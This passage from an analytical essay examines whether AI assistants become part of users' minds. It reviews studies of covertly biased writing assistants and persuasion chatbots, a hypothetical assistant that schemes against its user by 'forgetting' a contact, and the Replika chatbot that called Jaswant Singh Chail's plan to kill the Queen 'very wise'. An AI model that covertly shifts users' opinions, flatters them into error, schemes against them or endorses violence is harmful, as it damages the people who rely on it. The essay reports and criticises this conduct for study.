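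Only 10 per cent of participants noticed that the suggestions were one-sided when the assistant agreed with them, and 30 per cent when it didn't. When Jakesch and colleagues asked participants whether the assistant had inspired or changed their argument, about a third of those it agreed with said yes, compared with about a fifth of those it disagreed with.

These figures don't quite show that people mistook the assistant's opinion for their own. A ten-point difference could mean that the assistant changed one person's answer in ten, in which case most of those who denied its influence were right. To tell, we would need to know what each participant thought beforehand. Jakesch and colleagues asked about this only at the end, because people who have just stated an opinion tend to stick to it. But the assistant had shifted the answers to that question too, by 14 per cent of a standard deviation.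 Some people apparently remembered their original opinion as closer to the assistant's view than it had been, and people who think they have always held an opinion won't notice that it changed.

Participants' writing favored the same view as the assistant's suggestions from the first sentence, so the assistant doesn't seem to have influenced them mainly by argument. If it had, its influence should have grown as they read more suggestions. Jakesch and colleagues think some participants may have inferred their opinions from what they found themselves writing.

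*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci et al., 2026) reports two further experiments with 2,582 people in all. According to UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known*, the assistant suggested left-wing positions on the death penalty and genetically modified organisms, and right-wing positions on fracking and voting rights for convicts. Users' views shifted towards the suggested positions, and shifted more than the views of people who read similar suggestions as fixed text. Particle.news, in *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, reports a shift of roughly half a point on a five-point scale and says it occurred even when people didn't accept the suggested text.

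Again, most participants noticed neither the bias nor the change in their own views. Scientific American reports that the researchers' warnings about the bias didn't help, whether given before or after the task. Cloud-Otto can stop following his app once he knows what the update did, but a writer who learns that her assistant is biased can't as easily discard the thoughts it prompted, because she has no record of which ones they were.

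### Following wrong answers with confidence

Puzzles have agreed answers, unlike the question of whether social media is good for society, so they make it easier for an experimenter to tell whether an assistant has led people astray. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used seven questions of a kind that tempts people into a quick mistake. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

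In their first study, 121 people worked alone in a university laboratory and 238 could consult ChatGPT. For each question, hidden instructions made ChatGPT give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation. People consulted it on about half of the questions. When they did, they followed 93 per cent of its right answers and 80 per cent of its wrong ones.

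Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", adopting an AI system's answer as one's own judgement with little scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, such as using a calculator for one step while still thinking about the problem. The 80 per cent figure somewhat overstates the surrender, because the assistant's wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway. The share of questions people got right is a better guide.

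| Correct answers | Working alone | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third study, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third study, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the first study, having an assistant that was wrong lowered people's accuracy by about 14 percentage points, even though they didn't consult it on nearly half of the questions. People with access to the assistant were also more confident, at 77 per cent on average compared with 65 per cent among those who worked alone, and getting more wrong answers from it didn't significantly reduce their confidence. Some of this extra confidence was justified. The assistant was right about half the time, so people who had it got about 51 per cent of the questions right overall, five points more than people working alone. But their confidence rose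 by about twice as much as their accuracy.

A second study, with 485 people, gave some of them only thirty seconds per question. This made them less accurate but no more likely to consult the assistant. In the third, with 450 people, about half earned twenty cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42 per cent of the wrong advice they got, compared with 20 per cent in the other group. However, payment and feedback improved people's thinking in general. The group that received them also did much better on the one question they had to answer alone, and a wrong assistant still left them 19 points below that level, compared with 12 points in the other group.

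Shaw and Nave suggest that people may come to believe that the AI's reasoning is their own. Confidence ratings can't establish this, because people can be sure of an answer they know isn't theirs, as a student might be after copying from the cleverest person in the class. *Doom Researching* (Adhikari, 2026) cites a more relevant study, in which Fisher, Goddu and Keil found that searching the internet led people to overrate the knowledge in their own heads. Adhikari predicts that chatbots will strengthen this illusion because their fluent answers resemble the user's own reasoning.

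### Eight weeks of covert argument

Ruth's assistant worked slowly, during ordinary use. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) came much closer to testing this than the experiments with writing assistants did. The researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that secretly argued against each person's existing view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation with an AI that openly tried to persuade them.

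Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, which corresponds to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The one open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that experiments that make people sit through open persuasion probably overstate the danger to democracies, since a chatbot can't force its users into such a conversation.

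The covert effect is only about a sixth of what Jakesch and colleagues found after a few minutes of writing. They chose a topic on which few people have entrenched views, made their assistant as one-sided as they could, and measured opinions almost immediately. Their assistant could also contribute whenever a participant paused, and Ruth's could do so every time she went shopping. The covert chatbot could do so only when the policy came up, and someone who mostly wants recipes or help with a spreadsheet may hardly ever mention it. The covert chatbot study therefore gives a good estimate of how far such a chatbot moves the average user on one policy, but the average may hide a larger effect on people who discuss that policy often.

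AI systems can persuade people who know that the AI is trying to persuade them. *Just the Facts* (2026), an experiment on conspiracy theories, found that telling people about this aim beforehand didn't detectably weaken the AI's effect. The effect dropped sharply only when the researchers stopped the AI from using evidence and reasoned counterargument. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that such changes can also last, with 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remaining a month later.

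*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a study of nearly 20,000 conversations in which AI systems shifted people's views roughly five points more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. But Tadepalli finds no evidence of comparable persuasion outside experiments, perhaps because few people ask a chatbot to change their political views.

### Why influence doesn't make an assistant part of the mind

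How much something influences a person is a poor guide to whether it is part of that person's mind. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla found that opinions changed much more when the AI was most obviously a separate party, arguing openly for a position. Nobody thinks a newspaper columnist is part of a reader's mind, even though a good column can change what the reader thinks.

These experiments compare what people think with and without an assistant. Clark would expect a difference because the assistant may be doing some of the thinking. Adams and Aizawa hold that for now all cognition happens inside the brain, but they would also expect a difference because people respond to what they read, so both sides can accept all the results.

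Failing to notice an influence does not make it part of someone either. Slow music may make shoppers linger without their realising it, but the loudspeaker is not part of them. Most participants also had no history with the assistant. They used it for a few minutes in a survey, whereas Otto carries his notebook everywhere and depends on it.

The way people wrote with the assistant is a better reason to count it as part of the mind. In Jakesch and colleagues' experiment, participants and the assistant wrote about a quarter of the sentences together, typically with the participant beginning a sentence and the assistant finishing it. Some people discover what they think by writing it down. If one of them types "The worst thing about social media is" and accepts the assistant's ending, the assistant has done some of the work she would otherwise have done herself. Her words also affect its next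 suggestion, which affects what she writes after that. For a few minutes, she and the assistant might pass Carter and Palermos's test, which requires a person and a device to influence each other continuously.

But Jakesch and colleagues had to weaken this mutual influence to run their experiment. At first, when a participant argued strongly for the other side, the assistant's suggestions followed her opinion. They therefore inserted a hidden reminder of the opinion the assistant was meant to promote just before the last sentence she had written. After that, the assistant still responded to her wording but much less to her view, just as Cloud-Otto's updated app responded to his location but not to his preferences. If the assistant was part of the writer's thinking at all, it was by helping her find words, since the researchers had chosen which side it would favor.

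### Treating AI as part of the self

In *AI as Part of Self*, Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) think AI now plays such a large role in how people direct their attention, reason and decide that we should model it as part of the self. People who work on AI safety often imagine a separate system that may pursue the wrong goals, and they look for ways to constrain it. Gutoreva and colleagues argue that this can't succeed, partly because AI affects what people attend to before they start to deliberate, and conventional oversight doesn't reach that far. In their view, safety has to come from "co-regulation", in which the person and the AI each constrain the other.

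They would leave people to set goals, judge values and interpret context, while AI finds patterns and draws inferences from large amounts of data. They also suggest explicit boundaries, such as requiring an AI system to justify its answers, state its uncertainty and use diverse sources. They acknowledge risks, including cognitive surrender and a "hollowed mind" that still looks productive but has lost the judgement to govern its tools.

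Their case for including AI in the self rests partly on a theory that the self is a model the brain constructs of the organism's past, present and expected future. Interaction with other systems can change this model. They add the biologist Michael Levin's idea that the boundary of a thinking individual depends on what it can measure and act on, so coupling the individual to something else may expand that boundary. But a wife may shape her husband's picture of himself throughout forty years of marriage without being a constitutive part of him. The brain's model can also be wrong about what belongs to the person, as felt ownership sometimes is.

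Outside constraints on AI may be justified even if the AI is part of the self. On Baker's view, a permanent, well-integrated pacemaker is part of the patient's body, yet regulators still test pacemakers before surgeons may implant them. Testing matters more when a device becomes part of someone, because the patient can't easily remove a faulty one. Gutoreva and colleagues' own proposals also seem to need outside enforcement, because a company that earns more when people accept its suggestions has little reason to volunteer evidence against them.

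Their claim that controlling the AI system alone isn't enough is better supported. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, the wrong answers did more harm to people who trusted AI more, and less to people who scored well on an intelligence test. An assistant could also obey every rule about forbidden content and still shift its users' opinions gradually, sentence by sentence.

To measure whether a person and an AI system are regulating each other, Gutoreva and colleagues suggest using the mutual information between the person's decisions and the system's, which is how much knowing one set of decisions helps to predict the other. This would measure how closely the two are linked, but not whether the link is healthy. Someone who copies every answer would get the highest possible score, and so would a careful thinker who independently reaches the same conclusions as a reliable assistant. Gutoreva and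 colleagues' alternative is to measure how far people's conclusions depart from the AI's suggestions, which is more useful if researchers know which suggestions are wrong, as Shaw and Nave did.

### Who does the regulating?

Clark also expects people to build AI into their thinking, as they have done with earlier tools. In 2025 he advised people to practise cognitive hygiene, which means learning which systems to trust, for what purposes, and when to check them. This leaves more to the person than co-regulation does. But both proposals rely on the person's judgement, which the assistant may have shaped, so the person's checks on the assistant may not be independent of it.

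Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how well people can do this checking unaided. Participants answered thirty questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI adviser for up to five minutes each. Each participant's adviser argued either always for the right answer or always for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the accurate adviser 67 per cent of the time and the inaccurate one 21 per cent. Without this feedback, the inaccurate adviser persuaded them 48 per cent of the time and the accurate one 38 per cent.

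So the correct answer, which came from outside both the person and the AI, regulated their trust. Cognitive hygiene should work reasonably well where such answers arrive quickly, as when a programmer runs code or a driver follows a route, but nobody gets a correct answer about the death penalty. Williams-Ceci and colleagues' failed warnings suggest that telling people to be careful is not a good substitute. Writing down an opinion before consulting the assistant might help more, because people could then compare their later view with a record the assistant hadn't influenced.

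They could also ask other people, but Jones and colleagues found in one experiment that participants trusted AI advisers more than human ones, by 83 per cent to 65. They also found that flattery was the strategy most closely associated with successful persuasion, so a friend who disagrees may be less persuasive than an assistant that compliments the user.

Long before AI assistants existed, people had to use their own judgement to check their judgement. A mother who wonders whether she is too strict with her son has to decide with the same temper and values that may have made her too strict. She can still make progress, because those faults don't affect everything she thinks and her son and sister will tell her what they see. If an assistant has influenced only her opinion about bedtimes, she can check that opinion against her other beliefs and what her family tells her. If it also chooses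 what she reads about children, summarises her sister's messages and drafts her replies, she has much less to check its influence against. How many things she relies on the assistant for may therefore matter more than how strongly it affects any single opinion.

Some influences also can't be detected by the people subject to them. No participant in Jakesch and colleagues' experiment could have learned from her own experience that the favourable assistant raised approval of social media by ten points, however carefully she examined her own thinking. The researchers could see the effect only by comparing her group with people who wrote unaided. This is a strong reason to keep outside oversight even if AI becomes part of people's minds, because outsiders can make comparisons that neither the person nor the assistant can.

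### A language model in place of a person

Experimenters can't ethically connect an AI system to someone's brain to see how much harm it can do, so researchers at the MIT Media Lab simulated the situation in *Simulating "Neural Integration" of Human and AI through Mechanistic Interpretability*. One large language model takes the place of the person, and a second system, which they call an AI-Symbiont, reads and alters the model's internal activity.

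A language model represents what it is processing as long lists of numbers, called activations. Researchers can run the model on two contrasting sets of examples, such as careful and careless reasoning, and calculate the average difference in activations. Adding this difference to the activations while the model works tends to steer it towards careful reasoning, and subtracting it has the opposite effect. The Media Lab team found that steering suited to a task improved the model's performance, but unsuitable steering reduced it by more. They suggest that the risks of badly aimed brain stimulation may substantially exceed the benefits of well-aimed stimulation.

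This asymmetry may apply to anything that already works well. Training has adjusted the language model to perform many tasks, so most interference would probably make it worse. Brain implants usually go to people whose brains aren't working well in some respect, so there is more to improve.

A brain also changes after surgeons implant a device, and the patient learns to live with it, as Patient 6 did in the seizure-prediction trial. Steering a language model this way doesn't change what it has learned, so the simulation can't show whether a person would adapt to the interference, come to depend on it or learn to resist it.

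The test scores can show that steering damages the language model's performance, which is roughly comparable to a threat to someone's interests. Steering can threaten self-government only if it overrides a judgement of one's own, and researchers would first have to show that the model has such a judgement. The model's reports would not establish how the steering feels either. It might produce the sentence "I feel like a robot", as some of Schüpbach's patients did, but it learned to do so from what people have written.

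The simulation doesn't help decide whether an AI-Symbiont would be part of the person, because the researchers gave the AI-Symbiont access to the model's activations from the start and called this "integration". The stranger who took over Alex's brain stimulator also had access to the inside of his brain, but was not part of him.

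## A companion chatbot and a plot to kill the Queen

In December 2021 a nineteen-year-old named Jaswant Singh Chail told a chatbot that he meant to kill Queen Elizabeth II, and it replied approvingly. He later pleaded guilty to three offences, and the sentencing judge set out the evidence in detail.

### Three weeks with Sarai

Chail planned to kill the Queen before he began using the chatbot. The judge, Hilliard (2023), said in *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* that Chail was angry about British troops' 1919 massacre in Amritsar. Chail told a psychiatrist that he had decided early in 2021 to avenge it by killing her. He applied to join the Grenadier Guards to get closer to her, and bought a crossbow on 9 November. He had also come to think of himself as Darth Chailus, a Sith Lord like the villains of *Star Wars*.

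On 2 December he joined Replika, an app on which people create artificial companions, and named his companion Sarai. They exchanged thousands of sexually charged messages, as Durbin, Mackintosh and White (2023) reported for the BBC. On 5 December he told Sarai that he was an assassin and asked whether it still loved him. Sarai replied that it was impressed and that it "absolutely" still loved him. The prosecutor read these answers aloud in court, BreakingNews.ie reported. On 11 December he said he would probably die achieving his purpose. Sarai replied that it wanted to prevent that, and that his purpose was to live.

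Six days later he wrote that he believed his purpose was to assassinate the Queen. Sarai called this "very wise" and, according to The New Daily (2023), added that it knew he was very well trained. On 22 December it reassured him that he could go after his target earlier than planned. On Christmas Eve he said he would die the next day. Sarai said it would never let that happen, but agreed they would be united in death.

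Chail sometimes doubted what Sarai told him. On 18 December he suggested that it loved him only because of its programming, and asked how much had been a lie. It answered that it was a robot "through and through". The next day it said their love was real.

On Christmas morning he used a rope ladder to get into the grounds of Windsor Castle, wearing a metal mask and carrying the loaded crossbow. He hid for a while, then walked up to a police officer and said he was there to kill the Queen. He later told the police that he had remembered Sarai, the chatbot that had encouraged the attack, saying that his purpose was to live, and had realised that he wasn't a killer. Hilliard accepted that this was why he gave up.

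Three psychiatrists disagreed about whether Chail had been psychotic. Hilliard concluded that Chail had lost touch with reality by Christmas, and that the psychosis began in September at the earliest. One of his delusions was that he was communicating with an angel through the app. But Chail had thought of killing the Queen before he became ill, so Hilliard held that his responsibility was "still significant". He sentenced Chail to nine years in custody and five more on licence, under an order that keeps him in Broadmoor, a high-security hospital, until he is well enough for prison.

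### A delusion spread across a man and a chatbot

Osler (2025), in *Hallucinating with AI*, is more interested in how people can come to hallucinate together with a chatbot than in the chatbot's invented facts, which people often call hallucinations. She starts from the theory of distributed cognition, which holds that thinking can take place across a person and their surroundings. For example, a long-married couple may reconstruct an old memory in conversation, each adding details the other had forgotten.

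Osler treats distribution as a matter of degree. It depends partly on how much information passes between the person and the other thing, how long the connection lasts, how easily the person can reach the thing, how much they trust it and how closely it fits them.

She describes two ways a delusion can become distributed. In the first, the error comes from the AI system. Her example is LLM-Otto, who relies on a chatbot to remember his favourite places in New York. The chatbot adds a "Yankee Museum for Contemporary Art", which doesn't exist, and he wanders around Manhattan looking for a museum he seems to remember. In the second, which she thinks Chail's case illustrates, the error comes from the user. Chail supplied the idea that he was a Sith assassin, and Sarai affirmed it and helped him develop his plans.

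The case is mixed by Osler's own measures. Sarai was always on Chail's phone, and its answers fitted what he had just written, but he had used it for only about three weeks and didn't fully trust it. Osler also speculates that Sarai's agreement might explain why Chail acted on his delusions when most deluded patients don't. The court record counts against this, because he had bought the crossbow and tried to join the Guards before he opened the app. There is better support for the weaker claim that the chatbot's supportive replies may have reinforced his intentions, since even the psychiatrist who thought Chail had never been psychotic said so.

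Osler's theory also doesn't imply that Sarai is part of Chail. Osler stays neutral about whether strongly distributed thinking is an extended mind. When a couple remember something together, the remembering may span them both, but the wife is not part of her husband. A delusion could span Chail and Sarai in the same way.

### Can a part of someone's mind seem like another person?

Chail could have planned the attack in a notebook. Osler thinks a chatbot is more seductive because it is a thinking aid that records and develops ideas, and it also seems to be another person who agrees with them.

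That agreement matters because people rely on each other to check what is real. Someone who hears a ringing noise may ask their partner whether they hear it too. A chatbot mostly takes the user's own account as its starting point, so it is a weaker check than it seems. In Osler's example, someone asks a chatbot how to recover a fortune that she says her mother is hiding in a Swiss vault, and it suggests talking to her mother and hiring a lawyer. It can't check whether the vault exists. When Chail asked Sarai if he was mad and it said no, he got little more than his own opinion back. The answer probably reassured him only because it seemed to come from somebody else.

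Sarai could have been part of Chail's mind even though it seemed to him like somebody else. Since childhood he had experienced four other figures, three men and a woman, whom he called angels. He told one psychiatrist that they had encouraged him, and he came to believe that the woman and the chatbot were the same person. At times he seems to have taken the angels for real beings, though his own mind produced them. As the brain implants showed, people can be wrong about what is part of them.

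Unlike the angels, the chatbot ran on a company's computers and produced sentences he hadn't thought of. This makes it more like a conversation partner, but may not rule out that it was part of his mind. In *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024) hold that thinking with generative AI is closer to thinking with other people than to using a notebook. They still allow that the AI's contributions can be a constitutive part of the person's own thinking.

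*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) gives a different reason for doubt. It argues that people who work with AI go wrong mainly by endorsing its answers automatically. Someone who uses a chatbot well therefore consults it as they would an expert, so the chatbot doesn't meet Clark and Chalmers's condition of automatic endorsement. If that condition is necessary, a chatbot can be part of someone's mind only if they use it carelessly. The paper avoids this result by favoring the idea of an AI extender, which doesn't require automatic endorsement.

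### A person extended by an AI and a person working with one

Hernández-Orallo and Vold use notation to distinguish an AI system that is part of a person from one that is the person's partner. If A is a person and E is an AI system, A[E] is the person extended by the system, a single thinker with greater abilities, and A + E is the two of them working as a team. They think whatever A[E] creates should belong to A alone, while the products of A + E might have more than one owner.

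They also say that E's lack of autonomy is "crucial" for it to extend A, because otherwise the two are collaborating. They call a system autonomous if it performs tasks on its own, as a delivery robot does.

Chail evidently thought of himself and Sarai as a couple, which would be A + E. But Sarai had no task of its own, and it doesn't seem to have had any settled aim concerning him. In a single conversation, it promised never to let him die and agreed to be united with him in death. A human accomplice who said both would have had to decide which he meant before the morning. The autonomy condition therefore doesn't clearly exclude Sarai from being part of Chail's mind, but he had used it for only three weeks and had doubts about it, which are still reasons to think it wasn't.

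The condition also fits badly with Hernández-Orallo and Vold's remark that a parent can extend a child, since parents are fully autonomous. They explain that in such cases they are interested in what the child can do with the parent's help, not in what the pair can do together. This suggests that A[E] and A + E describe the same pair in two ways, in which case the system's autonomy can't be what separates them.

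In *Varieties and dynamics of cognitive extensions via AI systems*, Cassinadri and Bianchini (2026) say that Hernández-Orallo and Vold wrongly assume both that an extender can't be autonomous and that it always enhances its user's abilities. They propose a framework that allows for autonomous extenders and for extensions with other effects. They use Fasoli's (2018) classification of the objects people think with, from *Substitutive, Complementary and Constitutive Cognitive Artifacts*, to distinguish AI systems that substitute for a person's thinking from those that complement it or help to constitute it.

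They are right not to require enhancement. On Hernández-Orallo and Vold's account, a system that only made its user think worse couldn't be an extender. This would settle part of the puzzle by definition, as Sandberg's definition of an exoself did. Inga's memory would still be hers even if it misled her every day, and by parity the same should hold for a device.

Whether they are right about autonomy depends on what the word means. If it means working without supervision, autonomy can't prevent a system from being part of a person, since most of the brain works without supervision too.

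The condition is more plausible if an autonomous system is one that has aims of its own and looks for ways to achieve them. If the condition is true in this sense, nothing with aims of its own can be part of a person. An AI system that pursues its own goals at its user's expense would then threaten the user as another agent would, like a dishonest adviser, however closely the two are connected. The puzzle would arise only for components without aims, such as Cloud-Otto's app, which sent him to the wrong place without trying to achieve anything. The danger that people who work on AI safety most often describe, a system that pursues the wrong goals, would always come from outside the person.

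Korsgaard's comparison between a person and a city makes this less certain, because every part of a city has its own aims. The general who turns his troops on the government has ambitions, and he still belongs to the city. But he could also leave and serve another city, whereas an addict's craving can't move to another person. An AI system with aims is more like the general in this respect, because it could keep pursuing its goal with a different user or with none.

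It may be best to apply the condition to particular activities instead of whole systems. Suppose the system Nadia uses in her job search remembers her contacts and also schemes to steer her towards an employer who has paid for the service. The remembering could be part of her mind even though the scheming belongs to another agent. If the system then "forgets" a contact at a rival firm to further its scheme, another agent has made part of her memory fail. Her position would be much like that of Alex, whose brain stimulator a stranger took over, except that the stranger would be inside the device.

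### Extenders and blame

Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025) show in *AI-Extended Moral Agency?* that even if an AI system is part of the person who uses it, this doesn't settle whether she is responsible for whatever the two of them do. They count someone as a moral agent if she can choose freely, deliberate about what she morally ought to do, and act on her conclusions. An AI system that is part of her can supply one of these abilities. For example, Riku can't read other people's emotions, so he doesn't notice when he has upset someone. A helmet that detects emotions lets him notice, and he becomes responsible for how he treats people in situations where he wasn't before.

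An extender can also take an ability away. Reko uses an assistant to plan his busy days, and it gradually takes over until his choices are no longer free. Jari buys a memory enhancer that sometimes shows him events that never happened, and he begins to base his moral decisions on them. A dutiful woman leaves hard moral questions to a device and loses her motivation to do what it recommends, because the reasons no longer feel like hers. Telakivi and colleagues think it would be unfair to blame these people for failing to do what they no longer can. But they also think it matters whether the users chose the device knowing the risks, and that the designer may be responsible instead.

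Telakivi and colleagues also notice that people tend to count a helpful device as part of the agent but not a harmful one. It is natural to say that Riku and his helmet together make up a moral agent, but that Reko is a moral agent whose device is getting in his way. They suggest that this difference can be defended, because what makes up a cognitive system is a separate question from what makes up an agent. Reko's assistant might do some of his thinking without being part of him as an agent. Tomczyk (2023) similarly argues in *The Locus of Agency in Extended Cognitive Systems* that people can accept extended minds without accepting extended agents.

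This is a reasonable way to talk about agency, but Reko doesn't need it as an excuse. Chail's psychosis was part of his own mind if anything was, yet Hilliard took fourteen months off the sentence for the most serious charge, under the Treason Act, because of Chail's mental disorder. Sarai's encouragement came from a commercial product, and Hilliard made no separate reduction for it. Being outside a person is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for an influence to reduce their blame. Hilliard instead considered how well Chail could judge and control what he was doing, and how he had got into that state. Chail's responsibility remained significant largely because he had formed the plan and begun to act on it while he was well. One could likewise ask what Reko knew when he installed the assistant, and what he did when he first felt that he was losing control.

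The maker of a device doesn't escape blame either just because the device has become part of someone. A company that sells a faulty heart valve can't excuse itself by saying that the valve now belongs to the patient. Hernández-Orallo and Vold expect companies to try a similar excuse with extenders, since software licences already tend to put responsibility on the user. They also warn that where the law forbids an autonomous system, a company might get round the law by having a person do what an extender suggests, which would leave that person to blame for decisions they had hardly made.

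### Chatbot friends as hostile scaffolding

Chail was lonely, as are many users of companion chatbots. Sahebi and Parvizi-Wayne (2026), in *LLM-"friends" are hostile scaffolds in the age of loneliness*, argue that these companions damage their users' overall interests. Users come to depend on them as they would on an addictive drug, risk losing social and moral skills, and are likely to become less motivated to seek out other people. On Timms and Spurrett's definition, the companions are hostile as well as harmful because a company profits from the harm. Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel companionship*, also argue that AI companions can exploit vulnerable users.

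Chail's case only partly supports this argument. Replika's maker gained nothing from an attempt on the Queen's life, so Sarai was not hostile scaffolding for that plan. But a company that offers companionship gains when its users keep talking, and a companion that approves of everything is pleasant to talk to. Osler doubts that companies will discourage such conversations, because they build the emotional connection that brings users back. If so, the company profited from Sarai's agreeableness, and the encouragement to kill was a by-product of it, just as near misses on a slot machine are a by-product of how designers map the reels.

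It is harder to say how much companion chatbots harm the average user. Osler notes that they may also relieve loneliness and shame. To show that a companion undermines someone's interests, we would have to know what that person would do without it. Showing that it is worse than a good friend isn't enough, because many users don't have one.

The argument also doesn't establish whether a companion is part of its user's mind, since a hostile scaffold can be inside or outside the mind. Perhaps a woman who has talked through every decision with a chatbot for five years does some of her deliberating in those conversations. If so, part of her own mind would have caused her loss of social skill, and someone who took the chatbot away would be interfering with her thinking.

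### Restricting a system that people think with

Bye and Kuhlmann (2026), in *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism*, take up this last point. They accept that products that simulate affection for profit can seriously harm people, especially children and people in crisis. But they object to rules and designs that treat everyone who has a sustained relationship with an AI system as confused. Their argument about liberty has roughly these steps:

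1. Some people rely on an AI system so regularly that it is part of the environment in which they think, and perhaps part of their minds.
2. Restricting such a system therefore interferes with how those people think, as well as with a product.
3. People have a right to control their own thinking, which Bye and Kuhlmann call cognitive liberty.
4. So whoever restricts the system needs a justification in proportion to what the restriction takes away.

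Like the complaint about the removal of Rita Leggett's implant, the argument doesn't require the extended mind thesis. Bye and Kuhlmann point to OpenAI's retirement of its GPT-4o model in 2026, which affected an estimated 800,000 users. When people complained, commentators treated the complaints as proof of unhealthy dependence instead of asking what the users had lost. Bye and Kuhlmann think that for people living with isolation, trauma or a history of betrayal, the alternative to talking with an AI system is often silence.

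They add that users are often uniquely well placed to say whether a system helps them think. Users are well placed to say what a conversation feels like and what it lets them do. But the participants in Jakesch and colleagues' experiment couldn't tell that a writing assistant had shifted their opinions, and Chail would probably have said in December 2021 that Sarai was helping him. Users' reports count as evidence, but other evidence can outweigh them.

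The argument also limits what companies may do. If restricting a system interferes with its users' minds, so does redesigning it to keep them talking, and profit is a weaker justification than safety. A rule against engineering emotional dependence may therefore protect cognitive liberty. China adopted such a rule in 2026, and according to Bye and Kuhlmann, major platforms responded by removing their companion features. Users lost relationships that the rule might have let them keep without the engineered dependence.

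So it matters a good deal how narrow a restriction is. If Replika had closed Chail's account on 5 December, when he first called himself an assassin, Sarai could not have called his plan wise on the 17th. But it also could not have told him on the 11th that his purpose was to live, which he remembered in the castle grounds. A rule that only stopped the chatbot from approving of a killing, and alerted someone who could help, would have interfered much less with his thinking and still allowed that message.
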